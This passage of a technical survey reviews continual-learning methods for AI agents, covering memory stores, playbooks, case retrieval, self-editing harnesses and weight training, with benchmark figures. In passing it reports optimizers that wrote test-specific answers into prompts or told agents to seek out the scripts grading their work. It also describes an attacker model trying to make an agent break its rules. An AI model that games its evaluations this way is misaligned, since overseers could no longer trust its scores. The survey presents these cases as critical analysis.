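Chhikara and colleagues tested both versions of Mem0 on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each, using GPT-4o-mini. Another model judged the answers. Mem0 scored 66.9% and the network version 68.4%, while an ordinary search through chunks of the conversation reached 61.0% at best. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored higher, at 72.9%, but it added 26,000 tokens for each question, compared with about 1,800 for Mem0. It was also slower. Mem0 returned 95% of its answers within 1.4 seconds,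 compared with 17.1 seconds for the full conversation.

A 26,000-token conversation fits easily in the context window, so LOCOMO does not test agents where they most need a memory store. Plain context also beat memory systems in a later comparison on series of tasks. LOCOMO's questions are about facts in the same conversations, so it measures recall, and an agent could answer them all without having become better at a job.

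### A playbook that grows by small edits

To improve at a job, an agent needs advice as well as facts. If the model rewrites its page of advice after every job to keep it up to date, it can lose most of the content in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure, which it calls context collapse, in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. The system was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 rounds, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

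Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole page. It keeps a "playbook" of short separate entries, and one model plays three roles:

- The **generator** attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
- The **reflector** reads the record of the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
- The **curator** turns those lessons into a few new entries.

Ordinary code then merges the new entries into the playbook, so the model cannot shorten existing entries in this step. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or harmed, and a separate step removes near-duplicates.

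On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, the plain agent averaged 42.4%. With ACE, an agent that first built a playbook on training tasks scored 59.4% on separate test tasks. It still scored 57.2% when the reflector had no correct answers, because crashes in the agent's code also provided feedback. Zhang and colleagues also let agents learn during the test, attempting each task before learning from it. In this setting, ACE scored 59.5% if it started with a playbook from the training tasks and 56.1% if it started with nothing, while Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%.

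The test tasks were new, but they used the same simulated apps. AppWorld also groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing variants of one request, so an agent that learns during the test may soon get a task very similar to one it has just done. The results are good evidence of generalisation to similar tasks, but they provide no evidence about other kinds of work.

ACE depends heavily on its feedback. In one finance test, the model labels items in company filings. The base model scored 70.7%, and a playbook built from training examples with correct answers raised this to 78.3%. When ACE learned during the test without correct answers, it scored 67.3%, below the base model. On a second finance test, which involves calculation, learning without correct answers raised the score from 67.5% to 78.5%. An agent can evidently learn without correct answers on some tasks, but it is hard to know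 in advance which ones.

Playbooks also get long. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which compares ACE with a method that trains the weights, used ACE's public code. The code kept adding entries without effective pruning, so the experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries. A provider can lower the cost of a long playbook by saving and reusing its processing of unchanged text. In a trial with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that this cut ACE's bill for input text by 82.6%.

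### Choosing which past case to show

An agent can also store past cases instead of written advice. Each record contains a situation, what the agent did, and how well it turned out. *Memento* (2025) keeps a bank of such cases and trains only the part of the system that chooses which case to fetch. In the formula from *Memento-Skills*, this training changes μ, the probability of fetching an item, while the model's own behaviour p stays fixed.

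*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, picks one option and learns the reward for that option alone. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler sees only the payout from the machine they played. *OLIVIA* (2026), which describes this general setting, applies the same idea to an agent's choice of actions.

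In CASCADE, the options are past cases. Suppose the expense agent has used one dinner case for ten claims and got seven right, and has used a travel case once and got that claim wrong. If it always fetches the dinner case, it will keep getting about 70% right and never find out that the travel case would have worked nine times in ten. A bandit algorithm sometimes tries an option that has been used less, so one unlucky result doesn't rule it out for good.

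Guo and colleagues prove that CASCADE has "no regret" in the long run, meaning the average loss from not having known the best way to choose cases shrinks towards zero. The guarantee covers only how well the agent chooses from the available cases, so it doesn't ensure that any of them will help.

The CASCADE experiments cover sixteen tasks, including medical diagnosis, legal analysis, code generation and web search. CASCADE raised the average success rate by 20.9% over the same kind of model with no examples in its prompt. It also beat other memory methods and methods that train weights, which matters more because a model without examples is easy to beat. In both comparisons, the agent learns from a stream of problems and then faces more problems from the same stream. The results show that cases can help with similar problems, but not that experience with legal questions improves an agent's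 diagnosis.

### Changing the scores directly

Mem0, ACE and CASCADE put text in the prompt and rely on the model to act on it. Li and colleagues' JitRL method changes the scores the model gives to its possible actions.

After each attempt, a second model goes through the record and scores every step. For web tasks the scale runs from −3 (clearly harmful) to +3 (clearly useful). The value of a step also includes some credit for what followed:

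Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is a step's own score, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The web experiments used γ = 0.1, so the step's own score counts for most of the total, G. The memory stores the situation, the action and G.

When the agent is in situation s, it retrieves up to ten similar moments from memory. V(s) is their average G. For each possible action a, Q(s, a) is the average over only those moments in which the agent took that action. The difference is the estimated advantage of the action, or how much better it did than usual:

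A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The program then adjusts the model's original score z for that action:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · A(s, a)

β sets how strongly experience counts. Suppose an agent running an online shop has to find customer reviews, and can click either Catalog or Marketing. The model gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives Marketing an 18% chance.

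Now suppose the memory holds four similar moments. Clicking Catalog had values of −1 and −2, and clicking Marketing had values of 2 and 3. Then:

- V = (−1 − 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 0.5
- Q(Catalog) = −1.5, so A(Catalog) = −2
- Q(Marketing) = 2.5, so A(Marketing) = 2

JitRL divides these advantages by the largest absolute value, which gives −1 and 1. With β = 1, the scores become 1.0 for Catalog and 1.5 for Marketing, and the chance of clicking Marketing rises from 18% to 62%. With β = 2, it would rise to 92%. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues report a similar real case in which the reviews were under Marketing. Catalog's score fell from 0.90 to 0.40, and Marketing's rose from 0.70 to 1.40.

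If the memory has no record of an action, JitRL sometimes gives that action an optimistic value so that the agent will try it. This bonus is larger when the agent has retrieved few similar moments.

Li and colleagues prove that adding βA exactly maximises the expected advantage minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the distance between the new probabilities and the model's original ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new log-probability as the old one plus βA plus a constant. The proof assumes that the advantages are correct, but in practice they come from a model's judgement of each step. Because the advantages are divided by the largest one, the scores in the example would have moved just as far if the past values had differed by only a hundredth of a point.

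The main test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. The agent attempted every task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, JitRL succeeded on 51.4% of tasks, compared with 36.3% for an agent with no memory and 43.0% for one with transcripts of past attempts in its prompt. Because the agent had already tried each task four times, this largely shows reuse of what it learned on the same task. The same is true of the text adventure experiments, where the agent played each game 50 times.

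In a test of generalisation, Li and colleagues let the agent retrieve memories only from *other* WebArena tasks. JitRL still beat the agent without memory on all five websites, by between 1.5 points (on GitLab) and 18.6 points (on Reddit). But its lead over using the transcripts alone was less than a point on two of the five. The other tasks were also on the same websites, so the agent may mainly have learned where things are.

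Most of the benefit seems to come from having the right memories rather than from how the agent uses them. On a site for managing a shop, the agent without memory averaged 39.5%. Putting JitRL's retrieved memories in the prompt raised this to 48.4%, and using them to change the scores raised it to 52.3%.

JitRL's headline result is a score of 60.0%, against 46.1% for WebRL, a method that trains a model's weights on web tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because JitRL used Gemini and WebRL used Llama 3.1 70B. When both used Llama and learned from the same training tasks, WebRL scored 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%, though WebRL cost about $9,900 and JitRL about $200. JitRL's score was still far above the 12.7% that Llama scored on its own.

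### One comment per job

JitRL had five attempts at each web task, but in November 2026 Tan and colleagues published an experiment that allows one attempt and one piece of feedback per task, as in their formal description of learning. They built two long streams of tasks. One has 1,800 research tasks drawing on 252 AI papers and their code, and the other has 2,000 office tasks drawing on company files from five kinds of job. A typical task is to find some spreadsheets, analyse them and produce a formatted workbook.

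After each task, a model playing the user returns a score and a written comment, based on a marking scheme the agent never sees. If the agent hasn't produced a valid file, it scores zero. After the stream ends, the agent attempts 200 new tasks similar to the earlier ones.

Tan and colleagues compared a frozen agent with four learning methods. CASCADE and EvoSkill leave the weights unchanged, and EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills. REINFORCE++ and the team's own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, train the weights. The table gives results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that a company could run itself. "Gain" is the average difference from the frozen agent during the work.

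| Method | What changes | Gain, research | Gain, office | New research tasks | New office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Written skills | −1.1 | −6.5 | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Stored cases | +2.5 | +0.9 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

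CASCADE improved performance only a little during these jobs, and EvoSkill made it worse. Tan and colleagues found that text-based methods levelled off early, or got worse when the stored guidance didn't suit the current task. CASCADE and EvoSkill did both improve performance on the new tasks at the end, so the agents had learned something that carried over to similar work.

The learning mostly did not transfer to other tasks. On three outside benchmarks of research and office work, CASCADE scored within about a point of the frozen agent, and EvoSkill lost more than four points on two of them, but Self-Rewarded Exploration gained three to five points on all three.

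This is the most realistic of these experiments, but it doesn't show that storing lessons as text generally works poorly. Tan and colleagues designed the winning method, and they didn't test ACE or JitRL. Model size also matters. They swapped a larger model, GLM-5.2, into parts of the system and found that small models often didn't open the stored skills, and struggled to carry them out even when the text was already in the prompt. ACE's results on AppWorld, by contrast, came from a model with 671 billion weights.

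### Agents that rewrite their own program

A coding agent can also learn by changing its harness, because its tools and instructions are part of a program that it can edit like any other code. In SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, the best version so far proposes a change to its own code, the new version is scored on a benchmark, and the cycle repeats. SICA's score on a sample of real software bugs rose from 17% to 53%.

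The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of its earlier versions and can branch from any of them. This helps when a change that looks useless at first turns out to be a step towards a better design. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Both systems used benchmark scores to decide which versions to keep, so part of their improvement may come from fitting those particular tasks. In tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes also helped with other models and programming languages, which is better evidence of generalisation.

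People still designed the process by which these agents improve. A later system, Hyperagents, makes that process editable too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) points out that the evaluation of Hyperagents remains limited to benchmarks.

An agent that edits its own harness can break something that used to work. One precaution is to test every change on old tasks as well as new ones. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a model proposes several replacements for a part of the harness, such as a prompt. The program tests each one on current tasks and on a set of "historical anchors", and keeps the best one that passes. If none passes, the old part stays.

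### Does a second round undo the first?

Wang and colleagues tested whether improvements to an agent's harness add up over two rounds of improvement. All three work at RELAI, which makes one of the methods they compared.

The experiment compared three methods for improving the same GPT-5.5 agent on 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve problems from a computer's command line. GEPA changed only the agent's prompt, Meta Harness changed its code, and RELAI-VCL could change either. Each method had 200 trial runs on 12 tasks in the first round, then another 200 in the second, with ten more tasks added. Only RELAI-VCL rejected, during its search, any change that made the agent worse at a task it could already do.

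Every agent attempted each test task twice, so the percentages come from small numbers of attempts.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | 56.8% (25 of 44) |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17 of 24) | 54.5% (24 of 44) | 72.7% (32 of 44) |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% (16 of 24) | 68.2% (30 of 44) | 59.1% (26 of 44) |
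| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 72.7% (32 of 44) | 77.3% (34 of 44) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both transferred to new tasks and kept improving. The results fit this conclusion, but the margins are tiny. GEPA fell below the unchanged agent by one attempt, and RELAI-VCL finished two attempts ahead of GEPA.

The middle column also mixes the new tasks with the 12 that each method had practised on. Subtracting the first column leaves 20 attempts at new tasks. The unchanged agent succeeded in 10 of them, GEPA in 7, RELAI-VCL in 13 and Meta Harness in 14. Meta Harness therefore generalised best after the first round, by one attempt.

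The edits are more informative than the scores. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second, and much of the new text was lessons listed under the names of individual tasks. One lesson gave the exact location of a file that the test for a web server task would look for. This reuse explains why GEPA did well on the tasks it had just practised. Meta Harness instead made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command had finished.

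RELAI-VCL's changes contained no task names, but they told the agent to look for the scripts that would check its work. This could help on any Terminal-Bench task where the agent can access such a script, but it would not help an agent whose work isn't checked by a script.

Meta Harness is the only method whose score fell in the second round, from 30 successes to 26. Every change it tried made the agent worse, but it still adopted one. Keeping the old version unless a new one scored higher would have prevented the loss. Wang and colleagues give no separate score for the first 12 tasks after round two, so it isn't clear whether the agent lost old abilities or did worse on the newer tasks.

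All three methods could also run each task many times and check the results automatically. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company often has only one record of a failure and no way to reproduce it or confirm that a fix works.

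## Experiments with learning stored in the model's weights

An agent that trains on its recent work changes θ instead of M, so it can apply a lesson without notes or a search. This training usually causes forgetting. Several newer methods reduce forgetting a great deal, but a method that does well in one test has sometimes done badly in another. None of the experiments below trained the weights of a frontier model. Most used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the largest systems.

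### How one lesson damages another

A network with only three weights can show the problem. Suppose it decides whether the expense agent asks for names. The first weight applies if a claim is over £50, the second if it is for mileage and the third if it is for a client dinner. The network adds up the weights that apply. A total of 1 means "ask for names" and 0 means "approve".

All three weights start at zero. The network correctly approves a £90 mileage claim, and wrongly approves Priya's £82 dinner. Training on the dinner changes each weight by

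η × (target − output) × x

Here η is the size of the step, and x is 1 if the weight applies to the claim and 0 if it doesn't. This update is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. With η = 0.5, the first and third weights each rise by 0.5 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.5. After this single step, the output for the dinner is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

But the mileage claim is also over £50, so its output has risen from 0 to 0.5, halfway to asking who was at the table, which is irrelevant to a mileage claim. The calculation included no mileage claims, so nothing in it counted against that change.

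Weights of ⅓, −⅓ and ⅔ would get both claims right. The network has room for both rules, but it forgets one because the step is based only on the other. The same thing happens in a language model, on a far larger scale.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

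The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In a second experiment, a simulated ant got better at walking during the first 3 million or so training steps and then got worse, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

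The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training except that at each step the program gives a tiny proportion of the less-used units new random weights, as at the start of training. This kept the networks able to learn throughout the experiments. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, but they can represent only linear relationships.

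Sutton has said that catastrophic forgetting can be cured, partly by continual backpropagation, but the 2024 experiments by Dohare and colleagues don't test this. In the experiment where a network had to keep recognising old kinds of picture, they kept training it on those kinds so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. They also used small networks, because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. The experiments on language models described below mostly measure forgetting, and many are probably too short to show a loss of plasticity.

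### Replaying old examples

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new. Suppose training in the three-weight network alternates between the dinner and mileage claims. The mileage output is wrong by 0.5 after the first dinner step, 0.125 after the second and 0.03 after the third. The weights approach ⅓, −⅓ and ⅔.

Replay also works well in language models. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (November 2026) trained a compact model to turn plain-language requests into settings for a computing platform, one family of requests after another. Without replay, the model left out required clauses for earlier families and used settings that didn't exist. With replay, forgetting was at most 0.07 on the paper's measure, and performance came within 0.05 of a model trained on all the families together.

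To rehearse old examples, the system has to keep them, and some platforms may not store past data for privacy reasons. A company that downloads a model usually doesn't have the model's training data either. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse grows with experience.

Another approach penalises changes to weights that matter to old tasks. In the example, the penalty would limit changes to the first weight, so training would mostly change the third. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that such penalties can need a lot of extra storage and computation in a language model.

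### Training fewer weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is a square table of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, an add-on of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights to train instead of 16.8 million. It is cheap, and an engineer can remove it. But the add-on affects every input that passes through the table, so LoRA can still cause forgetting.

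*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (May 2026) measured the trade-off between learning and forgetting by training a Qwen model on medical exam questions. Training all the weights gave the best medical score, 39.8%, but lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 9.3 points. LoRA reached 39.0% on the medical questions and lowered the TriviaQA score by 6 points.

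Sparse memory finetuning is more selective. Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its ordinary layers with a pool of a million memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token it processes. The slots are weights, so training can change them, and the method trains only those the model reads unusually often when processing the new material.

To find them, it borrows a formula from document search. A slot's score is

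(its share of all reads in this batch) × log[(|B| + 1) / (b + 1)]

where |B| is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that read the slot. Suppose the sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that takes 5% of the reads on the new fact but also appears in every general batch scores 0.05 × log(1) = 0. It probably does something general, such as grammar, and stays frozen. A slot with 2% of the reads that appears in only 9 general batches scores 0.02 × log(100.1) = 0.09, and is a candidate for training.

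In the main test, the model was trained on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89% when all the weights were trained, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The choice of which memory slots to train matters, since training every slot that the model reads when processing the new material also caused heavy forgetting.

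Lin and colleagues trained their model with memory slots from the beginning, which is a drawback because most models have none. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and still found little forgetting. The results were less encouraging in the May comparison, where the sparse method lost only about a point of general knowledge with the better settings but scored 36.9% on the medical questions, behind LoRA. A version that replaced an existing layer, as Lin and colleagues had done, forgot nearly as much as LoRA.

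A simpler fix may prevent much of the damage. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), from October, froze different parts of a model in turn and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that the new text rarely used. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant, ε, so even a weight with tiny gradients can move a long way. Raising ε for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. The eighth was unstable. The method needs no old data, but it works only during training; repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

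### Turning context into weights

A correction in the prompt often fixes a model's mistake, but only while the correction is there. Self-distillation trains the model to behave as if the correction were still in the prompt.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's worked example as the extra context. The "student" has only the task x, and the "teacher" is the same model with the task and the example c. The student writes an answer y, and training reduces

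L(θ) = average of log[π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c)]

over the student's answers. This measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the student asks for names 10% of the time and the teacher 90%, the distance is about 1.76. It reaches zero when they agree. Wherever student and teacher already agree, there is nothing to correct, so the training has less reason to disturb old behaviour. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by measuring the distance in the other direction.)

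Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model copy the expert's text word for word, including habits of style unrelated to the lesson. After ordinary fine-tuning on a tool-use task, a model with 7 billion weights was almost twice as far from its original behaviour as the teacher, which was the same model with an example in its prompt. The teacher was still good enough to learn from, since it solved 100% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the original model without an example.

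Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to another. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. This test included indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid in 2025.

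| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation almost matched a system that was always given the right article. But it needs a model that learns well from context. It did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points in one with 7 billion and by seven points in one with 14 billion, which is some reason to expect it to work in larger models. It also took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and the trained model sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

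Priya says what went wrong but doesn't write worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of feedback for training. In its method, SDPO, the model attempts a task, then acts as the teacher by recomputing the probability of each token in that attempt with the feedback in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The probability drops mainly where the code is wrong, so training changes that part most.

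In the usual alternative, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better*, published in July, that self-distillation does not always prevent forgetting. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version of SDPO whose teacher changed quickly along with the student collapsed completely after the third stage. GRPO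 gained less on mathematics and science at first but ended above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues suggest that detailed feedback on every token also passes on the teacher's mistakes and quirks, which then build up from one domain to the next. Their experiment tests SDPO rather than Shenfeld and colleagues' method, where a correct worked example steadies the teacher. It still rules out the simple explanation that training on its own answers is enough to stop a model forgetting, because models trained with SDPO do this and still forget.

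### Twenty facts in a row

In another experiment from July, the wording of the training data mattered more than the method. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model about the first nineteen.

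A model trained on each fact repeated in two fixed formats answered 1% of the questions correctly. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, raised this to 46%. Self-distillation with the same varied prompts reached 13% when the model trained on the teacher's answers, and 27% or 31% when it trained on its own, depending on the direction in which the distance was measured.

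Fine-tuning beat self-distillation here, the reverse of what Shenfeld and colleagues found. This may be partly because the fine-tuning examples were unusually varied and the model had to learn one fact at a time.

How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts. After learning ten later facts by repetition, the model correctly answered 8% or 9% of questions about the original fact, however it had learned that fact. After learning ten from varied examples, it correctly answered 44% or 48%. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repetition also changed the weights more, which could explain some of the difference.

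The model had not always lost forgotten facts completely. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact, the probability it assigned to the fact's statement still kept a median of 69% of its original rise. When the model got these questions wrong, it usually gave the newest fact instead. An agent with a crowded notes file can fail in the same way. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered.

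### Models that write their own training data

Priya's single remark provides much less training data than 24 varied examples, so something has to write the rest. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, in which the model writes its own training text. It reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. A LoRA update then trains the model on that text.

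SEAL also trains the model to write better self-edits, using two nested loops. The inner loop applies a self-edit and tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. The outer loop compares several self-edits by these test results alone and trains the model to write more like the best one.

A model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages it had not seen. Training it on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own self-edits to the training text gave 39.7% before the outer loop and 47.0% after it. Replacing the self-edits with text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave slightly less, 46.3%.

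A second test used visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and how to train on them. The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test covered only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse as it learned new ones. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself. People would then not be needed to write them, but a model that misunderstood a passage might put the same mistake in its answers and be rewarded for learning it.

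### Learning while reading

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is processing its input. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use it as a replacement for part of the context window. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain anything earlier, it predicts each token of the document as it goes, and after every 1,000 tokens takes a training step:

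Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over the last 1,000 tokens)

A model trained in the normal way gains little from these updates, because its starting weights W₀ were chosen to work well without them. Tandon and colleagues choose W₀ so that the model predicts well *after* the updates. During the original training, the model practises learning from every document in this way. To limit forgetting, the updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these is paired with a fixed layer that preserves what the model learned before.

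With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted text slightly better than one that could look back over the full context, and ran 2.7 times as fast. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (June 2026) added a similar method to existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. It reports that the models used long documents better without losing general ability.

Whether this is continual learning depends on what happens when the document ends. If the program restores W₀, the update doesn't persist, and the method is a way of learning in context that uses less compute. If it keeps the new weights, forgetting becomes a problem again, and these experiments don't measure what would happen over many tasks.

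*Nested Learning* (2025) takes the idea further by updating parts of one network at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slower ones change only in response to lasting patterns. For the expense agent, a fast part might hold the details of today's claim, and a slow part the rule about client dinners. The paper tests its model, Hope, on language modelling, long documents and continual learning, and examines how the number of memory levels affects learning in context. An approach like this could in principle protect old skills without storing old data, though these tests differ greatly from the work of a deployed agent.

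The name "nested learning" can also cover much simpler systems. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents whose medium-term and long-term memories store past prompts and responses. Updating these memories changes M but not the weights θ.

### Training an agent behind a chat interface

Most of these experiments train a model first and test it later, but *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trained one while it was working. An agent's harness sends requests to CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", as it would to any other model provider, and connecting the two takes a one-line code change.

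One processor answers requests while another handles training. The system stores each attempt with its reward. Once it has at least 32 examples, it repeatedly draws 32 at random, updates a LoRA add-on and loads the new version into the running model. An example stays available for up to 25 or 50 updates. This reuse is a form of replay, but its main purpose is to learn more from each attempt, since the agent meets each scenario only once.

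The test used 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20, and a model with 8 billion weights. In each scenario, the model had a set of rules, and an attacking model had up to three tries at making it break one, using feedback from its earlier tries. A program checked every response against the rules.

Fallah and colleagues compared three ways of training the weights against an agent that kept up to 20,000 tokens of past feedback in its prompt. "Transfer" is the success rate on groups of scenarios the agent had not yet reached. "Forgetting" is how many percentage points a group's score had fallen from its best by the end.

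| Method | Transfer | Forgetting | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Reusing examples made a large difference. With REINFORCE++, the final score was 31.2% when each example expired after one update and 43.9% when it lasted for 25, but training collapsed when examples lasted for 50. SDPO kept improving as this limit rose to 50.

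SDPO's success here is consistent with its failure over four domains in *Denser ≠ Better*, because SDPO specialises quickly and this experiment was narrow. All 100 scenarios came from one category of one benchmark, and the lesson was always to follow the rules and resist the user's attempts to override them. The transfer scores therefore show generalisation only to similar scenarios, and the reported results don't show whether the model became worse at anything else.

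The comparison with learning in context is also weak evidence against notes in general, because the agent received raw records of past attacks, with the oldest dropped when space ran out. Unlike ACE and CASCADE, it had no step for extracting lessons or choosing which records to show. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and have not yet tried it on ordinary agent work.

### Most work comes without an answer key

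CLaaS had a program that could check every response, Shenfeld and colleagues had expert examples, and SEAL had questions with known answers. A deployed agent usually has none of these. If Priya says nothing about a claim, the agent may have handled it correctly, or she may not have checked it. Training on every claim she didn't return would reinforce any mistakes she missed, and carelessly chosen training data can also shift a model's values.

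*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback that a deployment might produce. An outcome verdict is a single bit, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved. A correction gives the right sequence of actions after a failure. Both are perfectly reliable in the paper's experiments, unlike feedback from real users.

Even an accurate verdict on an agent's work doesn't show it how to do better, a problem Tan and colleagues call the exploration bottleneck. If an agent makes one attempt at a spreadsheet and the user rates it 0.4, the score indicates that the result was poor, but the agent has no better attempt to learn from.

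Self-Rewarded Exploration, which did best in their November 2026 experiment, gets around this by having the agent practise after the task. The system saves a copy of the files before the task begins. When the processor is free, the agent makes seven more attempts, each in a separate copy. A frozen version of the original model turns the user's comment into a marking scheme and scores the new attempts. The agent then learns from the differences between them, much as in GRPO.

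The model's scores are often too generous, but an error that is the same for all seven attempts cancels out when the system compares them. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the best-scoring attempt beats making only one if

(expected quality of the best attempt) − (expected quality of one attempt) > 2ε

where ε is the largest remaining error in any score. Suppose an agent produces a good workbook, worth 0.9, one time in five and otherwise a poor one, worth 0.4. A single attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of seven about 0.8. The extra attempts are then sure to help as long as the scores are off by less than about 0.15.

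The training did little damage to general ability. A small Gemma model scored 52.9% across seven tests both before and after the stream of office work. The method also worked with a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. In a shorter trial of 20 training steps, the trained model still beat the untrained one when 80% of the feedback was misleading.

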